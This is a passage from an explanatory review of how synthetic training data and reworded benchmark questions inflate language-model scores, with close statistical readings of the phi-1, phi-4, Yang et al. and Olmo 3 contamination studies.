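Phi-3-medium was trained on both web and synthetic text, and the newer models' training data included some new synthetic sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human text with synthetic text.

One explanation for the uneven results is that the model learned reasoning but few facts from the exercises. The synthetic-only model trained on each source more than 20 times, whereas trivia questions depend on details that may appear on only a few web pages. If this explanation is right, adding text with more facts should raise the TriviaQA score without lowering the reasoning scores, and the reasoning gains should carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem. The other explanation is that the exercises resembled the reasoning benchmarks. In that case, the reasoning gains should shrink on tests in other formats, and the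 TriviaQA score should improve mainly when the training data includes trivia questions.

Missing facts explain the drop in the TriviaQA score well. Web rewrites carry facts from the web, and including them halved the drop while the MATH score went up. In the trials of different mixtures, using much more filtered web text raised the TriviaQA score by 6.9 points compared with the final mixture.

The gains are harder to explain. In the synthetic-only model, HumanEval rose by more than twice as much as MBPP, a difference of 7 points. This could easily be chance. HumanEval has 164 problems and MBPP about 500, so the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the scores are treated as independent. A real difference would suggest fitting to HumanEval, because both tests contain short Python problems and a general improvement in programming should raise both scores by similar amounts.

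However, phi-4 improved on phi-3-medium's score by more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, which is modest evidence for better reasoning. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and requires more reasoning, so practice with four-option questions like MMLU's should have raised the MMLU score more. The evidence is only modest because phi-3-medium may already have gained most of what such practice could add to its MMLU score. Phi-4 also did well on a mathematics contest held after the team had collected its training data.

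The finished phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH and by 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. On PhiBench, however, phi-4 scored 56.2 and GPT-4o 72.4, even though the team had used PhiBench to tune phi-4. PhiBench is private and covers a wider range of tasks, so this result doesn't show that the MATH score is inflated, but it does suggest that phi-4 surpassed its teacher only on certain kinds of question. Phi-4 led Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model of the same size, by 4.8 points on MATH and 6.4 on PhiBench, so that lead did not shrink on the private test.

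### Low scores and the developers' explanations

Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 5.4 for the Qwen model. Abdin and colleagues say that they caused this on purpose by training phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer. The scoring rule, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct:

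$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{share correct} \times \text{share of attempts correct}}{\text{share correct} + \text{share of attempts correct}}$$

A model that guesses on every question and gets 6% right scores 6 on SimpleQA. If it declines 94% of questions and gets half of the rest right, it scores about 5.7, even though its wrong answers fall from 94 per hundred questions to 3. Before this training, phi-4 scored higher than the Qwen model. Phi-4's low SimpleQA score is therefore poor evidence that it can recall fewer facts, and the TriviaQA results are a better guide.

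The "Phi-4 Technical Report" also attributes a low result on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, to the scoring. Phi-4 scored 86.1 on DROP after one late round of training and 75.5 after the next. The explanation is plausible, since the model is unlikely to have lost that much reading ability so quickly, particularly when most of its other scores held steady or rose.

On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about things like length and layout, phi-4 scored 63.0 and the Qwen model 78.7. Abdin and colleagues accept this as a real weakness. Their synthetic data focused on question answering and reasoning, and the skills phi-4 learned from it didn't transfer to following instructions. They expect that synthetic data aimed at instructions would fix this, but only an audit test could show whether training on such data had improved more than the IFEval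 score.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Later developers have kept many of these steps, but few now build most of a training corpus this way. Tramel argues that elaborate pipelines like phi-4's are too expensive to scale beyond hundreds of billions of tokens and miss abilities that nobody thought to list. Cheap rewriting of existing text now produces most of the volume, while purpose-built exercises remain useful for code and reasoning.

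Whole synthetic textbooks have become easier to produce. Tao and colleagues start from a list of 15,387 academic disciplines, retrieve passages on each from an existing corpus, and group them by topic. One model plans a table of contents, and another writes each section from the retrieved passages. This process produced 686,000 books totaling 32 billion tokens. They chose the subjects mainly from a national classification of disciplines, so benchmark scores had less influence on the choice.

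In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) used the MMLU benchmark to choose subjects for the training data, picking five in which the smaller of two Llama models was furthest behind the larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote textbooks on each subject for four levels of reader, from high school to researcher. It also wrote questions on every section, beginning with simple recall and getting steadily harder. The researchers trained the student model on the textbooks first, then the easy questions, then the hard ones, with an equal amount of general text mixed in.

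The 3-billion-parameter student's average on the five subjects rose from 41.1 to 44.1, and its average on the other MMLU subjects rose by 0.7. Its GPQA score rose by 2.2 points, but the score of a 1-billion-parameter version fell by 0.7. Neither model improved on GSM8K, even though high-school mathematics was one of the five subjects. Some of the gains come from very few questions. In econometrics, for example, the larger student answered 40 of 114 correctly instead of 36. Choosing subjects by their poor scores and then measuring progress on the same test also tends to exaggerate gains, because part of a poor score is bad luck.

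Two other recent pipelines illustrate the remaining routes. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, describes prompts built from textbook keywords to draw out knowledge stored in the teacher. These prompts could also draw out any test questions the teacher has memorised. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes 2.83 trillion tokens of text translated from English into Indian languages, including mathematics and question-answering material. After training on a small selection of this and some human-written text, the model gained 9.8 points on Indian-language versions of GSM8K. A better command of the languages could explain the gain, and there's no evidence of leaked questions. But the usual search would have missed any English test question in the source text once it had been translated.

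A few teams now guard against format practice. *MiST* (2026), on training models for cybersecurity, treats multiple-choice layout as an indirect form of contamination and keeps it out of the synthetic data. Its filter for 13-word matches with test text also removed about 3.8% of samples, mostly synthetic ones. Some matches arose because the training text and the tests referred to the same catalogued software flaws, so the figure probably overstates how many test questions had leaked.

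Audits have also begun to look for text with similar meaning, not just the same wording. Neema and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers, and removed text whose similarity to MMLU content was above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. *Agent-R²* (2026), on synthetic office tasks for AI agents, gives reference points for these scores. Prompts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, had an average similarity of 0.43 to the nearest training task and 0.46 to the nearest other GDPval prompt. A paraphrase scored 0.93. These averages make widespread paraphrasing unlikely, but a few close matches could still exist.

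Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, audited 1,535 synthetic tasks for agents that work through text commands by comparing them with 3,251 benchmark items. None of the roughly 5 million possible pairs shared a run of 13 tokens. They then used several measures of shared wording to pick out 190 pairs for a language model to read in full, and it judged none contaminated. The model might never have seen a task that had the same solution as a test item but shared little of its vocabulary. The audit also covered only the task descriptions, but the student trained on 2,852 records of a teacher carrying out the tasks. Anything the teacher remembered from a benchmark would be in those records.

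## A worked example from phi-1

Microsoft Research removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems from phi-1's training data and retrained the model. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports separate results for the HumanEval problems with close matches among the exercises and for those without.

The experiment would be hard to repeat on HumanEval today. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the benchmark as a set of hand-written problems, but they have since spread widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that a recent model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems with their reference solutions, although its input contained only other problems.

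### What phi-1 trained on

Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters, and its pretraining text came from two sources. The larger was about 6 billion tokens of Python code and programming answers filtered from public collections. GPT-4 rated around 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, and a simpler program trained to predict those ratings filtered the rest. The other was just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, the teacher model, using prompts that varied the topic and the intended reader. After about eight passes through this material, the model solved 29% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Gunasekar and colleagues call this version phi-1-base.

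They then fine-tuned it for seven hours on 879,500 Python exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5. The exercises have the same layout as HumanEval problems and total about 180 million tokens, less than 3% of the distinct text phi-1 trained on. Yet fine-tuning on them raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. Phi-1-small, a smaller version with 350 million parameters, went from 20% to 45%.

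A jump of that size from so little text could mean that the exercises organised what the model had already learned about programming. It could also mean that the exercises included reworded versions of many HumanEval problems.

### How the pruning worked

The usual search for copied text found four HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and all four were false alarms. In one case, the shared words were just a definition of an integer's frequency as the number of times it appears in a list.

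Gunasekar and colleagues therefore measured similarity in two other ways. The first was the distance between embeddings of the two pieces of code, which is small when their descriptions, names and structure are alike. The second was the match rate between their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments or variable names. The match rate is 1 when the structures are identical. The team kept the embedding threshold fixed and tried four match-rate thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.8.

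"Textbooks Are All You Need" gives examples that show what these numbers mean. One HumanEval problem asks for the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other, and one exercise asks for the two closest holes on a line. Their solutions have a match rate of 1, so the exercise is a semantic duplicate. Another exercise asks for the average of the two closest numbers, and its match rate is 0.96. A pair with a match rate of 0.83 is only loosely similar. The HumanEval problem rescales a list to run from 0 to 1, while the exercise counts how many values fall into each of ten ranges.

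The team removed 42,500 exercises, about 5% of the total, at the 0.95 threshold and 354,000, or 40%, at 0.8. Each time, it retrained phi-1 on the remaining exercises and compared the retrained model with StarCoder, an open programming model with 15.5 billion parameters.

### Where phi-1's lead came from

*Textbooks Are All You Need* gives percentages for each group of problems. They convert to these numbers of problems solved:

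| Threshold | HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a close match | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 93 without | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 116 with a close match | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 14 | 13 | 15 |

The original phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder solved 68. At the 0.95 threshold, phi-1 solved 17 more than StarCoder among the problems with a close match and 2 fewer among the others, so its whole lead of 15 came from problems that resembled its exercises.

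Semantic duplicates can't have been necessary for phi-1's total score, although the results above look like clear inflation on their own. The model retrained without the matching exercises still solved 83 problems. It solved 5 fewer than phi-1 among the problems with a close match and 5 more among the rest. It beat StarCoder by 12 problems in the first group and 3 in the second.

The heavier pruning did lower the total number of problems solved, to 74. The retrained model solved 8 more problems than StarCoder among those that had a match before pruning, and 2 fewer among the rest. Models retrained at the two thresholds in between solved 74 and 76 problems.

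Comparing phi-1 with its earlier stage, phi-1-base, is more informative than comparing it with StarCoder. Phi-1-base solved about 48 problems, and training on the full set of exercises added 35. When the team removed 40% of the exercises, including everything that looked even vaguely like HumanEval, training on the rest still added 26. About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the exercises that most resembled the test.

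### How much of this could be chance

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy than two separate exams would be. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of that difference:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

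Here *p* is the share of problems that one of the models solves and *n* is the number of problems. For the 93 problems without a close match, *p* is about 0.29 and the standard error is 0.047, or between 4 and 5 problems. Neither phi-1's deficit of 2 problems nor the retrained model's lead of 3 can be told apart from zero. For the 48 problems at the lower threshold, the standard error is about 3 problems, so the deficit of 2 can't be told apart from zero either.

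Phi-1's lead of 17 on the other 71 problems is about four standard errors, and the retrained model's lead of 12 is nearly three. On the whole test the standard error is about 6 problems, so the original lead of 15 is probably real, but the lead of 6 that remained after the heaviest pruning could easily be luck. These error bars are also slightly too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

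The retrained model can also serve as the reference model in the gap formula for inflation. If the matched problems are the public test and the others are the new test, phi-1's inflation on the matched problems is 12 points at the 0.95 threshold, 5 at 0.8, and 15 at each threshold in between. Each estimate has a standard error of 7 or 8 points. Some inflation is likely, but the experiment is too small to measure it precisely.

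The team reports only one training run per threshold, and random variation between runs probably explains why the total rose from 74 to 76 when it pruned more heavily. The team also saved six versions of phi-1 during fine-tuning and kept the best, but doesn't say which measure it used to choose. If it used HumanEval, the published score is a little too high. For instance, if the scores of equally good versions varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six would score about 2.5 points above their average.

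### What the matched problems have in common

StarCoder never trained on phi-1's exercises, but it solved 58% of the 71 matched problems and only 29% of the others. The matched problems must therefore be easier for some other reason. They are probably the standard tasks of introductory programming, which GPT-3.5 tends to produce when asked for exercises and which also appear all over the web.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched the collection of public code that StarCoder's base version trained on. They found programs matching the reference solutions to 31 HumanEval problems, although the collection's makers had already filtered it for copies. The base model solved 64.5% of those 31 problems and 22.6% of the rest. It may have done better on the 31 partly because it had seen the solutions and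 partly because the problems were easier, and HumanEval is too small to separate the two effects.

Phi-1's pretraining text came partly from the same collection, but the pruning covered only the exercises, so solutions to HumanEval problems could have stayed in the filtered code or the synthetic textbooks. When interpreting the retrained model's score, "no close match" therefore means only that there was no close match among the exercises.

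The loss of 9 problems may also be partly the result of less practice. An exercise on finding the closest pair of numbers is reasonable material for a programming course, whether or not HumanEval has a problem like it, so removing 354,000 exercises took out a good deal of ordinary teaching. Removing the same number of exercises at random and retraining would have shown how much of the loss came from reduced practice, but Gunasekar and colleagues report no such run.

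All the exercises left after pruning still had HumanEval's layout, so the experiment can't measure the value of practice with the format. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that its model sometimes answered HumanEval problems with an empty function or a comment telling the reader to insert code. Adding a file name and a line announcing the correct implementation of "the code exercise" to the prompt raised the model's score from 33.6% to 40.8%, or about 12 more problems, without any further training. Phi-1's developers used the prompted version of StarCoder in the pruning experiment, which makes the comparison fairer, but part of the 26-problem gain that remained after pruning could still come from familiarity with the format.

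### Fifty unconventional problems

Gunasekar and colleagues also commissioned a new test. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the finished model, wrote 50 problems in HumanEval's format that were unlikely to occur in real programs or textbooks. One problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries in even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the expected logic, so a nearly correct program earned partial credit.

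| Model | HumanEval | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 51% | 52% |
| Phi-1-small | 45% | 45% |
| StarCoder, without the extra prompt | 34% | 51% |
| Phi-1-base | 29% | 37% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 29% | 38% |

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrinks from 17 points on HumanEval to 1 on the new test, and phi-1-small goes from 11 points ahead of StarCoder to 6 behind. With 50 problems, the standard error of a difference is up to about 7 points, so the new test can't show which of phi-1 and StarCoder is better, but it would probably have shown a lead as large as the one on HumanEval.

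The two columns use different scales, and partial credit may help some models more than others. StarCoder's HumanEval score is low partly because it was tested without the extra prompt, which would have cut phi-1's lead there from 17 points to 9. However, GPT-4 may favour phi-1's answers because phi-1 was trained on text from GPT-3.5, a related model.

Comparing phi-1-base with phi-1 avoids some of these difficulties because they are the same network before and after training on the exercises. The exercises added 22 points on HumanEval and 15 on the new problems. If the two scales were equivalent, about two-thirds of the gain would have carried over to problems designed to be unlike anything in the training data. This is the paper's best evidence that the exercises taught something general, at least for completing short functions.

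### Outside the format

Evidence from other formats is mixed. The tasks that Riddell and colleagues print from MBPP, the other Python benchmark, are worded as one-sentence requests. Phi-1 scored 55.5% on MBPP and StarCoder scored 52.7%, a much smaller lead than phi-1 had on HumanEval.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can read code instead of writing it. For each of 800 short functions, the model must either predict the output or find an input that produces a given output. Phi-1 scored 23.3% on outputs and 13.9% on inputs, among the worst of the twenty models tested. StarCoder's base version scored 33.3% and 31.6%. With 800 questions, differences this large aren't chance. They don't prove that phi-1's HumanEval score is inflated, because a person can also be better at writing code than at tracing it, and StarCoder has twelve times as many parameters. But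 among models that hadn't trained on GPT-generated exercises, higher HumanEval scores went with higher CRUXEval scores, and phi-1 scored lower on CRUXEval than that pattern would predict.

Phi-1's developers also report that it performs worse when a request is long or contains grammatical mistakes. In one example, it correctly wrote a neural network with three layers but failed when asked for four. It tended to succeed again once the prompt included an extra line importing the relevant library. The developers suspect that phi-1 struggles with long requests because most of its training exercises have short prompts. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, blocked the model's most probable choices for the first few tokens of each answer, and its HumanEval score fell from 52% to 27%. They call overfitting "a plausible concern", though a small model may simply be worse at recovering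 from a bad start.

Phi-1 also showed signs of wider learning. After fine-tuning, it could write small programs with graphics libraries that the exercises didn't cover, while phi-1-base produced nonsense. These are only a few selected examples, but they are consistent with the 15-point gain on the unconventional problems.

### The developers' conclusion

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that the pruned model beats StarCoder "by a large margin" and that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance. They add that the unconventional problems gave the same ranking as HumanEval, with phi-1 again significantly ahead of StarCoder.

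The paper's numbers don't support the statements about StarCoder. After the heaviest pruning, phi-1's margin over StarCoder is 6 problems, about one standard error, and on the unconventional problems it is one point. Phi-1-small also fell behind StarCoder. It would still be impressive for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to match one with 15.5 billion on short functions, but that is a smaller claim than beating it.

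"Textbooks Are All You Need" has a stronger case on contamination. Most of the improvement from the exercises remained after every exercise that closely matched a test problem was removed, and much of it also appeared on deliberately unusual problems written by a separate team. It is still unclear how far the improvement extends beyond short functions with a written description. Removing individual exercises can't settle that, because all the others have the same form.

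## Reworded test questions in training data

The usual search for shared runs of words is good at finding copied test questions. *K2-Horizon* describes a careful version that gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short questions. About 87% of the matches in the K2 Team's main count were nearly exact copies. The team searched for questions from 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reported results, so anyone testing the models on another benchmark can't assume its questions were removed.

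### One question in two wordings

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a reworded test question that a search for matching text misses. In a GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. A language model reworded the problem, changing "She eats three for breakfast every morning" to "She consumes three of them for her morning meal". Janet still earns $18 a day, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row, so a search for shared runs of eight words finds nothing.

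Searching for shorter runs of matching words would catch more rewordings, but it would also delete text that contains no test questions. Yang and colleagues show two different MMLU questions about group theory that a word search wrongly matches because both offer the same four combinations of "True" and "False" as answers.

The usual alternative is to compare the meanings of two texts using their embeddings. The two versions of the duck problem should have a high similarity, but someone still has to choose a cutoff. MMLU's abstract algebra questions resemble one another so much that a cutoff of 0.4 flags many pairs of different questions, while a cutoff of 0.8 misses reworded sociology questions.

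Yang and colleagues tested both methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs for each. The search for ten-word runs found none of the rewordings. One embedding model did well on English rewordings in all three subjects but missed nearly all the Chinese translations. Another, trained on several languages, did well on the translations but missed most English rewordings of US history questions.

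Their own detector uses embeddings to retrieve the training items most similar to each test question, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is a rewording. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if a method finds nothing, was at least 0.94 on every set of rewordings and translations. But the non-matching pairs in this test were random and therefore easy to reject, so the score is little evidence of how GPT-4 would treat two problems that are closely related but different.

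### Training on reworded tests

Yang and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on reworded versions of entire test sets to see how much this training could raise their scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

These scores put small models level with GPT-4, which scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Even training on C versions of the problems raised CodeLlama's Python score to 48.2, and training on versions in five languages raised it to 67.1.

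This was an extreme case, because the rewordings covered every test question and, on MMLU, the models went through them 16 times. Yang and colleagues also held out no questions, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned anything that would help with other problems. It does show that a word search can fail to flag a dataset containing rewordings of an entire test.

They then ran their detector on public training sets. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 synthetic programming exercises from an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 12.8%. Evol-Instruct-Code had 13 and CodeExercise-Python had 26. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has an exercise with the same task. It is a standard beginners' task, like many of phi-1's, so it could be written without having seen HumanEval.

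Reworded test questions also appear in training data written by people. The MATH benchmark's test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its official training set includes a question about how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The detector found 79 such cases among MATH's 5,000 test questions.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a larger search and then measured how semantic duplicates affect scores. They chose Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They computed embeddings for all the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and for a 1% random sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

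Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They looked for duplicates of the short Python tasks in MBPP and of 468 harder problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. For each problem, they took close matches, usually the top 100, from each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the training item set the same task or one that included it. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

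The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to find out how often the judge was wrong. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the training item, missing 30.4% of those pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. Among pairs that weren't duplicates, it flagged at most 5.5% in any category.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their percentages are lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged and they did not search most of the pretraining data. This is reasonable for MBPP, where the single closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of problems, but less certain for CodeForces. With 100 candidates from each of five datasets, the judge would have checked about 234,000 CodeForces pairs, of which 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates, or about one in 200. A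 false-alarm rate of half a percent could produce that many, and 190 labelled pairs are too few to rule out such a rate. The second judge should have removed many false alarms, but the true share could still be somewhat below 76%.

The definition of a duplicate matters more than the judge's mistakes. Another language model sorted the pairs by type:

| Relation of training item to test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
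|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Translation or complementary problem | 3.5% | 13.0% |

In one published MBPP example, the test question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Many teachers would call the training item ordinary instruction. The search found widespread overlap between training data and tests, but much of it involves items far less similar than a reworded question would be.

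### What the filters removed

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters, and some standard alternatives, to the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matches of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: runs of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
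| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.5%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data and had presumably removed most of the easily detected copies, so these figures don't measure how well the filters work on contamination in general. A filter that compares wording also cannot match two different problems that share an algorithm. The table shows that filtered data can still contain many semantic duplicates.

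Filtering by embedding similarity wouldn't have solved the problem either, because any cutoff would delete much harmless text or keep many duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, the judge labeled only 60% to 85% as duplicates, and many duplicates scored lower.

Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since corrected this. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had already risen by 10 points in the previous stage of training, whose data contained no copies, so general improvement could also explain it.

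Nine model releases in the survey by Spiesberger and colleagues reported using a filter, and whenever the developer explained the method, it compared wording. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter based on meaning but gave no details. NVIDIA has since published one, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, that works much like Yang and colleagues' detector. It shortlists possible matches using both shared words and embeddings, and a language model then decides whether each training item copies or paraphrases the test question, or gives away its answer or method.

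NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered questions, including paraphrases, translations and more abstract versions, mixed with a similar number of harmless items from the same fields. It recognised 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents that work through text commands, and 79.1% of those from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, and wrongly flagged one harmless item. On the real data for the stages after pretraining, the filter removed 20,671 items, about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 6% of the benchmark questions. The judge does far better than a word search, but it still misses some altered questions, and the results don't cover pretraining data, which is much larger.

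### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half at random, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for each training item. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning might give somewhat different numbers.

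Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, the researchers used murder mysteries from the benchmark MuSR. A program builds each mystery from a tree of clues about two suspects, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. The same tree can yield a new story, so duplicates are easy to produce. They also made versions that changed one or several branches of the tree without affecting the solution.

Each benchmark had a control, a related test on which scores should also rise if the model has improved broadly. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

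| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: same clues, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR: one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: several branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
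| ZebraLogic: reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic: shuffled and reworded | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| ZebraLogic: all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised the score by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. The model hadn't trained on duplicates of the unseen mysteries, so it can't have gained there by recalling particular solutions. It had apparently learned from the duplicates how to solve MuSR mysteries in general.

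The model may have learned this as much from the teacher's reasoning as from the mysteries. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on MuSR, and students that trained on its reasoning for three passes scored between 85.8% and 87.1%. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, the students scored between 81.3% and 82.5%.

On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered the model's score by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the altered puzzles, and the teacher's reasoning about them, differed too much from the original test. Exact copies helped, but Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles during reinforcement learning, so the supposedly unseen half was not really new to the model.

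On MBPP, training on exact copies of test problems mainly improved scores on the copied problems. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points (about two standard errors) and the HumanEval score by 12 points.

The researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training items whose embeddings were closest to each benchmark. Scores barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. They conclude that duplication caused the gains, rather than similarity of topic. This comparison is weak for MuSR because the closest items in Olmo 3's data had a similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual check found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them. A fairer comparison would have used benchmark-adjacent data, meaning new mysteries with different clues and solutions.

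### A more realistic dose

Training sets rarely consist of only half a benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion of duplicates based on their search. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates. From this, they estimated that each MBPP question has about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training items.

The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, all of which had only been through pretraining. A clean run used 10,000 ordinary examples. A contaminated run replaced 500 of those with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and a third run used exact copies instead. The table gives scores on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

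| Model | Before | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Models contaminated with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean models on mysteries that neither had seen. All three differences were statistically significant, but the tests account for variation between questions, not between training runs.

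The Olmo 3 result is weaker than it looks because about half of the final gap comes from a drop in the clean run's score. Halfway through training, the clean run was at 57.4% and the contaminated run at 56.5%. The clean run then fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The contaminated run finished 11 points above that, but only 5 points above the clean run's halfway score. The Qwen results are better evidence because the clean runs improved and still ended well behind. At the halfway point, the contaminated run led by 12.6 points for Qwen3.5 and 5.2 points for Qwen3.

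The experiment's rate of duplicates was more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. It was based on MBPP, whose short tasks are very common in programming material. CodeForces problems with any confirmed duplicates had about three each in the whole search. MuSR had none, yet murder mysteries made up 5% of the experiment's training set. The gain of 10 to 11 points is therefore a fair guess at what a heavily duplicated benchmark might show, and probably too high for most others.

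The seen half of MuSR shows why this sort of inflation is hard to notice. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models scored 99.2% and 100% on the seen mysteries, 34 and 25 points above their scores on the unseen ones. After training on semantic duplicates, the difference was only 5 points for Qwen3 and 3 for Qwen3.5. A developer who compared suspect questions with new ones from the same generator would notice training on exact copies but could easily miss training on rewordings. Koretz and colleagues had the same difficulty with the parallel form of their school test, on which coached pupils' scores barely dropped.

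### Whether the gains were shallow

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow generalization because scores improved on unseen questions from the same benchmark but mostly not on the controls. For MuSR, there is good evidence that the gains extended to unseen questions. Whether the control results rule out a broader improvement depends on how well the controls would have detected one.

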